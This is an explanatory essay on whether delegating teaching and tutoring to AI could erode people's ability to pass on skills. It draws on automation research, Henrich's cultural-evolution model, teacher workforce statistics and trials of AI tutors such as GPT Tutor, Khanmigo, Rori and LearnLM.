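# Delegating Teaching and Training to AI and the Loss of the Human Ability to Pass On Skills

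## The argument that delegating teaching to AI could block recovery

In the debate about AI and human skill, delegation means letting an AI system do a task that people used to do, so that they no longer practise it. Most of the debate is about whether people in particular occupations, such as medicine or programming, get worse at their work. A smaller part is about teaching. Societies that lost a skill have relearned it from people who could teach it, so a society that also delegates teaching to AI might be unable to relearn the other skills it has lost.

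Suppose a country has let AI systems read its X-rays for thirty years and now wants doctors to do it again, perhaps because the supplier has withdrawn. It has hospitals, textbooks, millions of archived images and plenty of willing students, but the last doctors who read X-rays without help have retired. Their successors learned the subject from an AI tutor, a system that teaches learners directly through explanations, questions and feedback, and then spent their careers approving the AI's readings. None of them has read an X-ray alone or taught a beginner. The country has to train instructors before it can train radiologists, and it has nobody qualified to train those instructors.

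The case is invented, and no direct evidence exists on whether a country could end up there. The reasoning behind it has five steps:

1. Relearning, which means regaining a skill that a society or institution has largely stopped practising, needs people who can teach the skill.
2. Teaching is itself a skill. Teachers keep it up by practice, and new teachers get it from older ones.
3. AI systems are taking over tutoring, lesson writing and the training of junior staff, and that is the work in which people practise teaching.
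4. If other sectors delegate their own work during the same years, their practitioners cannot fill in for the missing teachers.
5. The loss may therefore be hard to reverse.

On this account, human teaching capacity shrinks. This capacity is the number of people who can pass on a skill without AI help and how well they can do it.

### What evidence would bear on each step

Researchers can test the claim that relearning needs teachers against historical cases, provided the records show how many capable people remained at the start and how far learners got without their help. Cambodia's rebuilding of its schools after 1979 is one such case. One well-documented skill that people regained from books and experiment alone would count against the claim. The claim also rests on the unstated assumption that AI teachers are unavailable, distrusted or not good enough when recovery begins. A country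 that wants its radiologists back but still has a working AI tutor for radiology is in a much better position than the one in the example.

Most of the evidence that teachers keep their skill through practice is testimony. A teacher writing in Education Week (2026) describes how thinking through a text beforehand shaped the follow-up questions in class, and how reading every piece of student work showed who was struggling with what. On this view, teachers develop their craft through small, fussy tasks, which are the ones AI now takes over most easily. The blogger Andrew Old (2026), in *Deskilling Teachers Part 3*, accepts that teaching experience gives useful feedback but doubts that teachers get worse at the job when resources and tools make it easier. A direct test would take AI away from teachers who had planned lessons with it for several years and compare their lessons with those of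 similar teachers who had always planned their own.

Figures on how many teachers use AI are weak evidence of whether AI is taking over the practice of teaching, because they mix very different uses. The relevant measure is how many hours of teaching practice are lost on each task. Timothy Cook, who teaches third grade, reports in *In training educators to use AI* (2025) that he saves hours by using AI for parent newsletters, student data and compulsory planning documents. But Cook objects to a $23 million programme in which the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, joined with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, including for "instructional planning". A survey would count both Cook and a teacher who has stopped planning lessons as users of AI, though only the second has delegated any teaching. The Wharton researcher Alp Sungu, whom FutureEd quotes, suspects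 that many teachers do use AI "as a crutch".

The claim about practitioners is easier to examine, because a field can have plenty of practitioners and too few teachers even without AI. US nursing is now short of teachers, and its many working nurses have not closed the gap. According to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet*, nursing schools turned away 92,672 qualified applications in 2025, and most schools that answered its survey gave a lack of faculty as a top reason. The share of nursing faculty aged 65 or over doubled from 16.9% in 2017 to 34.2% in 2024.

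Still, the reasons are partly mundane. A nursing professor with a master's degree earns $82,762 on average, while the median for advanced practice nurses is $134,920. Four in five of the vacant posts require or prefer a doctorate, and schools also lack classrooms, budgets and hospital placements. A government that needed teachers quickly could raise the pay, waive the doctorate and recruit from the many nurses who know the work. In step 4 of the argument, the country has no such practitioners to recruit either. Testing this would require counting the people in each sector who can still do the work unaided, with all the counts taken in the same year.

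The argument concludes that the loss may be hard to reverse. Nobody can observe this directly yet, so the evidence is indirect. Economic models can show under what assumptions lost knowledge stays lost, and programmes that stopped and restarted can show how much time and money it takes to recover from a gap. "Hard to reverse" could mean that recovery takes a generation longer than it should, or that it never happens. There could be good evidence for slow recovery but only weak evidence for permanent loss.

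### Doing, supervising and teaching

The argument relies heavily on the premise that people who can do a job, or check it, often can't teach it. Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described something similar in operators of automated industrial plants. Bainbridge wrote that the knowledge an operator needs to handle unusual situations "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". People who are taught it as classroom theory, without suitable practical exercises, probably understand little of it and remember even less.

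One task in such a plant is moving the process from one output level to another by hand. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings back and forth around the target.

An operator who supervises an automatic controller, rather than making changes by hand, must know what correct behaviour looks like, notice departures from it, and take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for only about half an hour when little happened on the display. Physical skill also fades without use, so formerly expert operators who have only monitored for years may make the process swing back and forth when they take over.

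An instructor needs skills that operators and supervisors may lack. Bainbridge recommends simulators for training on rare faults, which the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The instructor has to choose those faults and put them in a sensible order. When the output swings under a trainee's control, the instructor also has to work out whether the trainee misjudged the adjustment or misunderstood the plant. Even an excellent operator may never have had to explain any of this, and a supervisor who has only watched the controller has little knowledge to pass on.

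Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s, which former manual operators were monitoring, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. This arrangement works well while the first generation stays. If the same is true of teaching, measurements taken in the 2020s, when nearly every working teacher learned to teach before AI, will understate the eventual effect.

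Recent medical literature distinguishes between skill loss in people who are already trained and in those still learning. Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person once had, through lack of use, while never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol use both terms in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), along with mis-skilling, the adoption of an AI system's errors or biases. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Deskilling’ is bad. This is worse* (2026), Stephanie Smith Budhai, who trains teachers at the University of Delaware, gives the example of students who cannot write a topic sentence because they have always asked AI for one.

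Colonoscopy illustrates both deskilling and never-skilling. The physician Samir Grover discusses a study of doctors whose clinics introduced an AI detector. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in about 28% of procedures before the introduction and about 22% afterwards, a drop that may reflect deskilling. Grover then asks about a trainee who has had the detector switched on for nearly every early procedure and has no earlier skill to lose. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect never-skilling in this trainee. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with the detector to trainees who learned without it, and trainees who learned without it are getting harder to find.

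The difference matters for recovery because a deskilled doctor can practise again and has some memory of what good work felt like, while a never-skilled doctor needs a teacher. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) warns that AI which keeps supplying the answers could leave a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without it. The data so far are thin and mixed. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) cites both the colonoscopy result and a report that radiology residents' error rates improved with AI, and quotes Laurah Turner, a medical educator, who says that nobody has yet run a matched comparison.

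### From Forster to the present worry

The idea predates computers and appears in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in underground cells and a worldwide Machine supplies all their needs. They spend their days giving and hearing lectures, many compiled from earlier ones, and one admired speaker urges the audience to "beware of first-hand ideas". No one alive understands the Machine as a whole. The "master brains" who did have died, leaving full written directions, but each successor has mastered only a portion of them. When faults appear, people complain to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually admits that the Apparatus itself needs repair.

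Teaching has the same role in the five-step argument, as the repair system for all the other skills. Retellings of Forster's story tend to leave out the people who still live on the surface, outside the Machine, and whom a dying character expects to carry on. The collapse is total only for those who delegated everything, so it also matters in the real case whether some group never did.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) takes up Forster's story and estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived spent on the order of a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. That total includes both pupils' and teachers' time and comes to roughly ten years per life. Russell argues that until now each generation has had to rebuild civilisation in its own minds, because the knowledge in a book is of no use until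 somebody reads and understands it. Machines that hold the knowledge and also act on it remove that necessity. Once the practical incentive to pass knowledge on disappears, he writes, "it will be very hard to reverse the process."

In Russell's account, skills could be lost because people no longer have a motive to learn them. Any one person may find it pointless to spend years learning what machines already know, and if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons and thinks the remedy has to be cultural. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell adds that grades, accolades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because competence has been useful, and that the habit of learning might decay very fast once it no longer is. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a race of "lotus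 eaters". Well-designed machines might refuse to do everything for people, but because exertion is tiring, people may choose to build machines slightly more helpful than is good for them.

If a lack of motive were the only obstacle, people would start learning again once a crisis made human skill useful. But the crisis wouldn't supply anyone to teach them. The five-step argument goes further than Russell's on this point, and it needs evidence that Russell's doesn't.

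Jim Germer, an accountant married to an elementary school teacher, makes that further claim in *What Happens When the Last Pre-AI Teachers Leave the Classroom?*. Germer argues that new teachers who wrote their college essays and lesson plans with AI cannot show a child how to build an argument from nothing, because "you cannot give what you do not have". In Germer's projection, one teacher with 25 pupils a year teaches 750 over thirty years, some of those pupils become teachers, and within two generations most teachers depend on AI.

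The principle is hard to dispute, but the projection is less certain. A pupil has many teachers, and just one who can write unaided may be enough to pass on the skill. For the loss to compound as Germer describes, nearly all teachers would have to depend on AI, or the dependence would have to be concentrated among the people who train them. Germer bases the projection on observation and inference and gives no counts.

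Calculators offer a reassuring precedent too. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, recalls the fear that they would destroy children's mathematics. Schools adapted and the fear proved unfounded. The editorial reports doubts about the comparison, because AI extends to judgement and interpretation. Calculators also left in place the teachers who could do arithmetic and decide what children still had to learn by hand.

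### The opposite hope

Many children have no good teacher, so an AI tutor would replace nobody, and without it they would have very little. Despite the worry about lotus eaters, Russell lists "teaching children to read" among the things that general-purpose AI could make available to everyone, if politics and economics allow. There is also hope for advanced training. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore tells Cottingham that AI can show students far more cases than any single hospital could, answer them instantly and adjust to each student's level. A fourth-year medical student in New York describes practicing psychiatric interviews with an AI system before meeting patients, and arriving less anxious. Liu also worries about never-skilling, and wants students to prove that they can reason alone before they use AI as a clinical tool.

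The hope directly challenges the argument, because it implies that AI could increase human teaching capacity. A girl who learns algebra from a tablet in a village without a mathematics teacher may grow up to teach it there. Nursing schools that turn applicants away because they lack faculty might train more nurses, and later more nursing professors, if AI took on part of the instruction. Trials of AI tutors provide evidence on whether such learners can do the work without the tutor. Whether they can teach it is a separate question, and the girl adds to human teaching capacity only if she can explain algebra to another child without the tablet.

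## How a society's teaching capacity renews itself and runs down

A society's capacity to teach any skill grows as new teachers join and shrinks as teachers retire, quit or die. The girl who learned algebra from a tablet would add one person to that capacity. The rate at which new teachers join depends on the people who can train them. Capacity also shrinks when teachers stay in the job but lose the skill, which doesn't show up in staffing records.

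### Running down

In a hypothetical workforce of 3,000 teachers, spread evenly across thirty-year careers, a hundred retire every year. If recruitment stops, a third will have left after ten years, two thirds after twenty and all of them after thirty.

Suppose schools keep hiring teachers, but the new recruits can teach only with AI help, which is roughly what Jim Germer fears. The headcount stays at 3,000, while the number who can teach unaided falls by a third in ten years and to zero in thirty. Staffing statistics would not reveal this decline. There would be time to react, because 1,000 of the original teachers would still be working in year twenty and could train others.

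Real teachers leave faster than those in the invented workforce, where 3.3% retire each year. Across 19 countries and economies, an average of 6.5% of fully qualified teachers left the profession in 2022/23, according to *How severe are teacher shortages across countries?* by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). About half of those who left resigned, so roughly 3.2% of teachers retired or left for other reasons. The illustration is therefore about right for retirement but omits resignations. At 6.5% a year with no recruitment, half the workforce would be gone in a little over ten years.

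A teacher who resigns at 32 still knows how to teach, however. Human teaching capacity includes former teachers for as long as they could still do the job, so resignations shrink the workforce faster than they shrink the capacity. A government that needed more teachers could ask these people to come back, though some would have little experience. In five of the seven countries with data on seniority, at least 30% of those who resigned had taught for less than five years.

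### Teacher supply today, and the declines that came before AI

The best international source on teachers' ages is the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which in 2024 sampled about 280,000 teachers and school leaders, mostly in lower secondary schools. On average across OECD countries, teachers were 45 years old, 37% were 50 or over and 10% were under 30. A workforce spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 would have a mean age of 45, with 37.5% aged 50 or over and 12.5% under 30. The even spread in the illustration is therefore a fair approximation, though the actual workforce has slightly fewer teachers under 30.

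Some countries' teaching workforces are much older than the average. In Lithuania 58.4% of teachers are 50 or over, and more than half are in Portugal, Italy, Latvia and Estonia, according to The Brussels Times' *Women dominate EU teaching workforce as over 40% near retirement age* (2026). If everyone retired at 65, Lithuania would lose more than half its teachers within fifteen years. But a teaching workforce can also get younger. Between 2013 and 2023, the share of secondary teachers aged 50 or over fell from 69% to 52% in Italy and from 49% to 39% in Germany.

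Teachers' plans give some idea of future departures, though some who intend to leave will stay. The OECD's *Sustaining the teaching profession* reports from the same survey that about 20% of teachers under 30 intend to leave within five years, three percentage points more than in 2018. In Latvia the figure is 53%. Among teachers of all ages who don't expect to retire in that time, 17% intend to leave.

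Enrolment in teacher training ought to give the earliest warning of a fall in the number of new teachers, because a student who enrols today won't teach for several years. The share of teachers under 30 is a cruder and later measure. It has dropped in many countries since 2013, but the OECD attributes this partly to demographic change, later retirement and people entering teaching as a second career, so the drop doesn't prove that the job has become less attractive.

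Several of the declines that people might now blame on AI began well before it reached classrooms. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of the world's primary teachers who leave each year had already nearly doubled by then, as The National's *More than 40 million extra teachers needed worldwide by 2030, Unesco warns* (2025) reports from UNESCO data. Other measures had worsened as well:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
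|---|---|---|---|
| Primary teachers leaving each year, worldwide | 4.6% (2015) | 9% (2022) | The National |
| Secondary teachers aged 50 or over, OECD average | 36% (2013) | 38% (2023) | OECD |
| Students in schools whose heads say a lack of teachers hinders instruction | 26% (2018) | 47% (2022) | OECD |
| Primary and secondary teachers in Estonia who are not fully qualified | 7.6% (2014/15) | 19.1% (2022/23) | OECD |

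Teachers usually give low pay, stress and heavy workloads as their reasons for leaving. In 2024/25, 6.4% of qualified teachers in OECD countries left, according to Коваленко (2026), in *ОЕСР*, almost the same share as two years earlier, although the countries with data may differ. Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis, Says 50 Million More Teachers Needed* (2026) reports that UNESCO now lists AI, along with climate change, migration and crises, among the pressures that make teachers harder to recruit and keep. Because teachers were already leaving for other reasons, researchers will find it hard to isolate AI's effect on their numbers.

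UNESCO estimates that the world needs 50 million additional teachers by 2030 to provide schooling for every child. Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026) divides this into 44 million for primary and secondary schools and 6 million for pre-primary. The shortfall is measured against that goal, and the number of teachers worldwide is growing, according to the Teacher Task Force (2025), an international group that works with UNESCO. In *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*, 穆 (2026) reports that 58% of the new teachers would replace people who leave. That makes 29 million replacements and 21 million extra posts, on top of a present workforce of 107 million. In 2016 UNESCO put the gap for primary and secondary schools at 69 million, a figure that CICED, a Russian centre for education development, cites alongside the later estimate of 44 million.

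Demand for teachers is about to fall in richer countries. The OECD expects its member countries to have 9% fewer children aged 5 to 14 in 2033 than in 2024, though Pedro (2026), in *Fewer students, but that does not necessarily mean a smaller teacher shortage*, warns that teacher shortages may persist.

All of these statistics count people in posts. A teacher who plans every lesson unaided and one who couldn't plan any without AI each count as one, so the figures cannot show whether people are becoming less able to teach without AI.

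### Rebuilding from a small number

Rebuilding works like compound interest, because the people whom trainers train can go on to train others. Let N₀ be the number of trainers at the start, m the number of new trainers that each one produces in a round of training, and τ the length of a round in years. After t years the number of trainers is

N(t) = N₀(1 + m)^(t/τ)

The 1 in the bracket stands for the original trainer, who carries on working. The following numbers are again only illustrations. If 1,000 trainers each produce ten more every two years, there are 11,000 after two years and 121,000 after four. If each produces only two more and a round takes ten years, as in a long apprenticeship, the number of trainers triples every decade and takes about 42 years to grow a hundredfold.

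The formula leaves out retirement, which matters less than one might expect. In the slow case, the hundredfold growth would take about 47 years if a third of all trainers left in each ten-year round.

The speed of training also determines how much a small start matters. A country that begins with ten trainers instead of 1,000 catches up in just under four years if training is fast, and in 42 years if it is slow. A country with no trainers never gains any under this formula, since zero multiplied by anything is zero, so it would need some other way to produce its first one. Because very few capable people would be enough for a recovery, much of the disagreement about whether a loss would be permanent is about whether a few would survive somewhere.

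Both m and τ depend on the skill. The number of new trainers can't exceed the training span, which is the number of learners one teacher or expert trains at a time. A lecturer can explain the anatomy of the chest to 200 students, but somebody has to sit beside each of them while they read their first X-rays. The length of a round depends on what the recruits already know. Lithuania and Sweden train university graduates as teachers in intensive programmes that last about a year to a year and a half, which is possible because the graduates already know a subject.

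An expert who would teach well may still have an m of zero if they have no economic reason to take on juniors. Even in schools, where training newcomers is part of the system, only about one in four novice teachers in OECD countries has an assigned mentor, according to Education Today's *Teaching*. The share has risen in about a third of the education systems surveyed.

To keep the number of trainers steady, each one has to leave behind only one equally good successor over a whole career.

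That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If each learner ends up with 80% of their teacher's skill, then of the 121,000 trainers in the fast example, 1,000 are originals, 20,000 learned from an original and have 80% of the original skill, and 100,000 learned from those trainers and have 64%. The country gets its numbers back within four years, but five out of six of its trainers are at the lowest level. In Cambodia after 1979, the number of teachers grew fast and their quality was low.

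The slow route has the same problem if it passes on skill equally poorly. It needs more than four rounds of training to grow a hundredfold, and after four rounds that each pass on 80% of the skill, the newest trainers have only 41% of the original. A long apprenticeship would have to preserve much more of the skill to be worth the wait, and presumably it often does. A quick recovery would also benefit from keeping the original trainers in contact with later recruits, so that fewer people learn only from those trainers' students.

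### Henrich's model of lost skills

Copying loss on its own would have wiped out every craft long ago. If each generation kept 80% of a skill's quality, only about 1% would remain after twenty generations, yet people have woven nets and built canoes for far longer than that. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how skills survive poor copying and when they fail to.

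In Henrich's model, N people each have some level of skill, z. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, but a few end up better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake, and the following generation copies the best of those. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- Δz is the change in average skill. If it is negative, people are getting worse.
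- α is how far the typical copy falls short of the best person's skill. It is large when a skill is hard to imitate.
- β is how much the copies differ from one another.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of people who learn from each other.
- ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577, which comes from the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich uses for the results of copying.

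According to the formula, average skill rises when the best person's lead over the mean is bigger than the average loss in copying. With this curve, the most skilled of N people is on average β ln N above the mean. The typical copy is α below that person, but a few very good copies raise the average, so the average copy is only α − βε below.

A large population helps because its most skilled member is likely to be further ahead. Variation between copies also helps because sloppy copying that sometimes produces an improvement is better than copying that always goes wrong in the same way.

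Setting Δz to zero gives the critical population size:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

Below this size the skill declines. In an example with invented values, two skills both have β = 1. The easy one, with α = 5, needs about 83 people to avoid declining, while the hard one, with α = 8, needs about 1,670. If a population of 4,000 shrinks to 1,000, the easy skill keeps improving, but more slowly. The hard skill goes from improving by 0.87 per generation to declining by 0.52.

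Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to come from Tasmanians losing tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact, leaves out children and older people, allows for men and women learning different crafts, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 people learning from one another.

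The model also implies that rediscovering a skill isn't enough to keep it. Gifted people may reinvent the fish-hook many times, but if too few others are learning to make it, the skill is lost again through imperfect copying. A country that had lost its radiologists would face a similar problem if a handful of people used textbooks to teach themselves to read X-rays. Lost skills can be partly recovered, as in a 1912 account Henrich cites of the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people had forgotten how to make canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were regaining the skill, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local island group.

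### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate. If a plain spear and a club bring in enough food, people who stop making elaborate gear haven't failed to learn anything. Henrich had anticipated such arguments by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is similar and people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and proper canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the idea that a cold, maritime climate made such tools pointless, but the two places differ in many other ways.

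Even the facts about Tasmania are disputed. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that the model doesn't depend on fishing, because the other missing tools still need explaining.

In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues made a broader criticism of models that tie a society's technological development to its population size. They found no archaeological data showing that population size directly influences how fast technology develops, and they argued that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the models' predictions, according to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). The same four researchers extended the case in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic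 archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016).

Defenders of the model reply that the critics counted the wrong people. Henrich's paper does define N as the number of people who share what they know, so a small band in regular contact with its neighbours belongs to a much bigger pool than its own headcount. But this definition makes the model much harder to test, because archaeologists can't count who learned from whom 5,000 years ago. The evidence for the model as an account of prehistory is therefore weak, and its logic about copying and selection is more secure than its account of Tasmania.

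We can apply that logic to a modern profession, with some care. N would be the number of people who do the work unaided and learn from one another, so a country of 50 million with 300 unaided X-ray readers has an N of about 300. Teaching would affect α. Henrich's learners mostly watch and infer, while a good teacher breaks the task down and corrects mistakes, which should bring the copies closer to the original. If people became worse at teaching in general, α would rise for many skills at once, and the critical population would rise steeply. In the invented example, raising α from 5 to 8 multiplied it by twenty. This would be a reason to treat the loss of teaching as worse than the loss of any one trade, but it is an inference from a disputed model, and Henrich offers no measured values of α or β, even for spears.

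The model is too optimistic about skills that people learn through close supervision, because it lets everyone copy the best person at once. A spear-maker can work in front of a whole camp, but a radiologist can correct only a few trainees at a time, so the others have to learn from someone less skilled.

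## AI tutors and the human practice of tutoring

A radiologist or a classroom teacher can train only a limited number of people at once, but an AI tutor can respond to thousands of pupils, and each extra pupil costs almost nothing. If pupils learned as much from it as from a person, a society could end up with many more skilled people, some of whom would go on to teach. But people may get less practice at tutoring when pupils spend their hours with an AI tutor instead. Researchers have run many trials on what pupils learn from AI tutors, but have hardly studied the people who would otherwise have tutored them.

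### How an AI tutor works

Many AI tutors are ordinary chatbots with hidden instructions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe one called GPT Tutor, which they built for a high school in Turkey. When a pupil opens a problem, the program sends it to the chatbot (GPT-4) with hidden text containing the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. The pupil then types a question or an attempt. The hidden text also includes an instruction not to give the answer away, so GPT-4 replies with a hint, and then another if the pupil is still stuck.

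Other AI tutors differ in how much of the answer they eventually reveal. Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana use on WhatsApp, also begins with hints but explains the full solution if those don't help, according to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*. Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, appears beside a practice exercise and does not give the answer. Until early 2026, pupils had to click on it to get help.

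A plain chatbot has none of these restrictions, so a pupil can paste in the problem and copy out the answer.

### Wide access, little use

Plain chatbots probably reach far more learners than purpose-built tutors do. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users. People of college age send nearly half of its messages, and more than a quarter of those are about learning.

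Governments are buying purpose-built tutors too. Some US states are spending millions of dollars on products such as Amira, a reading tutor, according to SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. New Mexico requires schools to use Amira three times a year, but to test young children's reading, not to teach it. LA School Report describes how parents' objections led the state to allow an alternative. *Not everyone who teaches is a teacher* (Koopman, 2026) discusses a plan for AI robot tutors in 23,000 South African schools.

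Pupils often ignore the AI tutors that schools buy for them. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied 355 elementary pupils in two US districts who were supposed to spend two half-hour sessions a week with an AI reading tutor. Among those left to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Other pupils had a person beside them to encourage them, which added one to four minutes a week but didn't improve their reading scores. The pupils who did use the tutor were more likely to be high achievers already. Carly Robinson, who led the study, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never used the tutor enough for the researchers to find out whether it teaches them anything.

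In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools, covering 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended a remedial session most days. In randomly chosen grades, the schools used these sessions for Khan Academy exercises, with the AI tutor Khanmigo available to help. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

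The pupils in these sessions still learned more maths than the comparison group, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year and an estimated 0.14 for a full year of taking part. A gain of 0.14 would move an average pupil past about six in every hundred others. Human tutoring has larger effects, averaging 0.29 to 0.37 in the meta-analyses that Stanford's SCALE Initiative cites. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy exercises produce similar gains without AI, so Khanmigo may have contributed little.

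Results from Ghana were much better. In a trial of Rori with about 1,000 pupils in eleven schools, those who had two short sessions a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than their peers. This trial is the closest of all to the case of the girl who learns algebra from a tablet because her village has no mathematics teacher.

### What pupils can do once the tutor is gone

For human teaching capacity, what matters most is how learners perform when they no longer have the tutor.

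Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. They randomly assigned each class to practise maths with GPT Tutor, with a plain version of GPT-4 called GPT Base, or with only books and notes. Each of the four 90-minute sessions ended with an exam that pupils took without help. During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exams, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the book group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the book group, so the safeguards prevented the harm but the tutor produced no measurable gain.

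In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers conclude that GPT Base's errors were not the main reason pupils learned less. It did make many errors, and was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. But pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. The pupils didn't realise that they had learned less.

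Learners who know they rely too much on AI may still not cut back. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. All of them received AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help whenever they liked. Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. Those with the button knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. The harm came from requests for help on problems that were difficult but within the student's ability.

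University students given unrestricted access to AI have done better. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who weren't on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most AI users had asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but lost that advantage when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so part of this contrast may reflect differences between the students themselves.

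The most favourable result for AI tutors comes from Harvard, where 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another from a purpose-built AI tutor. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, an early version of Kestin and colleagues' *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, and in less time. The class was a strong comparison, since experienced instructors taught it and students spent much of it solving problems. But the test came immediately after the lesson. KQED reports that Kestin had also given the AI tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Students using the AI tutor therefore still benefited from his knowledge of teaching physics, just as the hints in GPT Tutor drew on Turkish teachers' knowledge of their pupils' mistakes. If teachers stopped acquiring that knowledge, future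 AI tutors would have to get it from somewhere else.

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, compared AI with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). They worked with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. A pupil who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a text chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote every message. In the others, LearnLM, a model Google had adapted for teaching, drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

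| Pupils who | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually got a question on the same topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Supervisors accepted about three quarters of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and the drafts contained only five factual errors. Supervisors most often edited a draft because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had run out of patience.

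Most of the models in these trials were old by late 2026. GPT-4 came out in 2023, the year of both the Turkish and Harvard trials, and Khanmigo was first built on it. Contractor and Reyes supplied GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes than GPT Base did. But pupils would still be tempted to copy, and might well be more tempted, since they could rely on a chatbot that is nearly always right. More accurate answers also wouldn't help pupils who never open the tutor.

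### The people who would have tutored

The trials were designed to measure pupils' learning, but their comparison groups suggest that AI tutors would often not replace anyone's work. The undergraduates without AI studied alone, as did the comparison pupils in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which covers trials of Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16. Human tutors are also scarce and expensive. Oreopoulos and Low write that an intensive tutoring programme often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, compared with about $15 for Khan Academy with Khanmigo.

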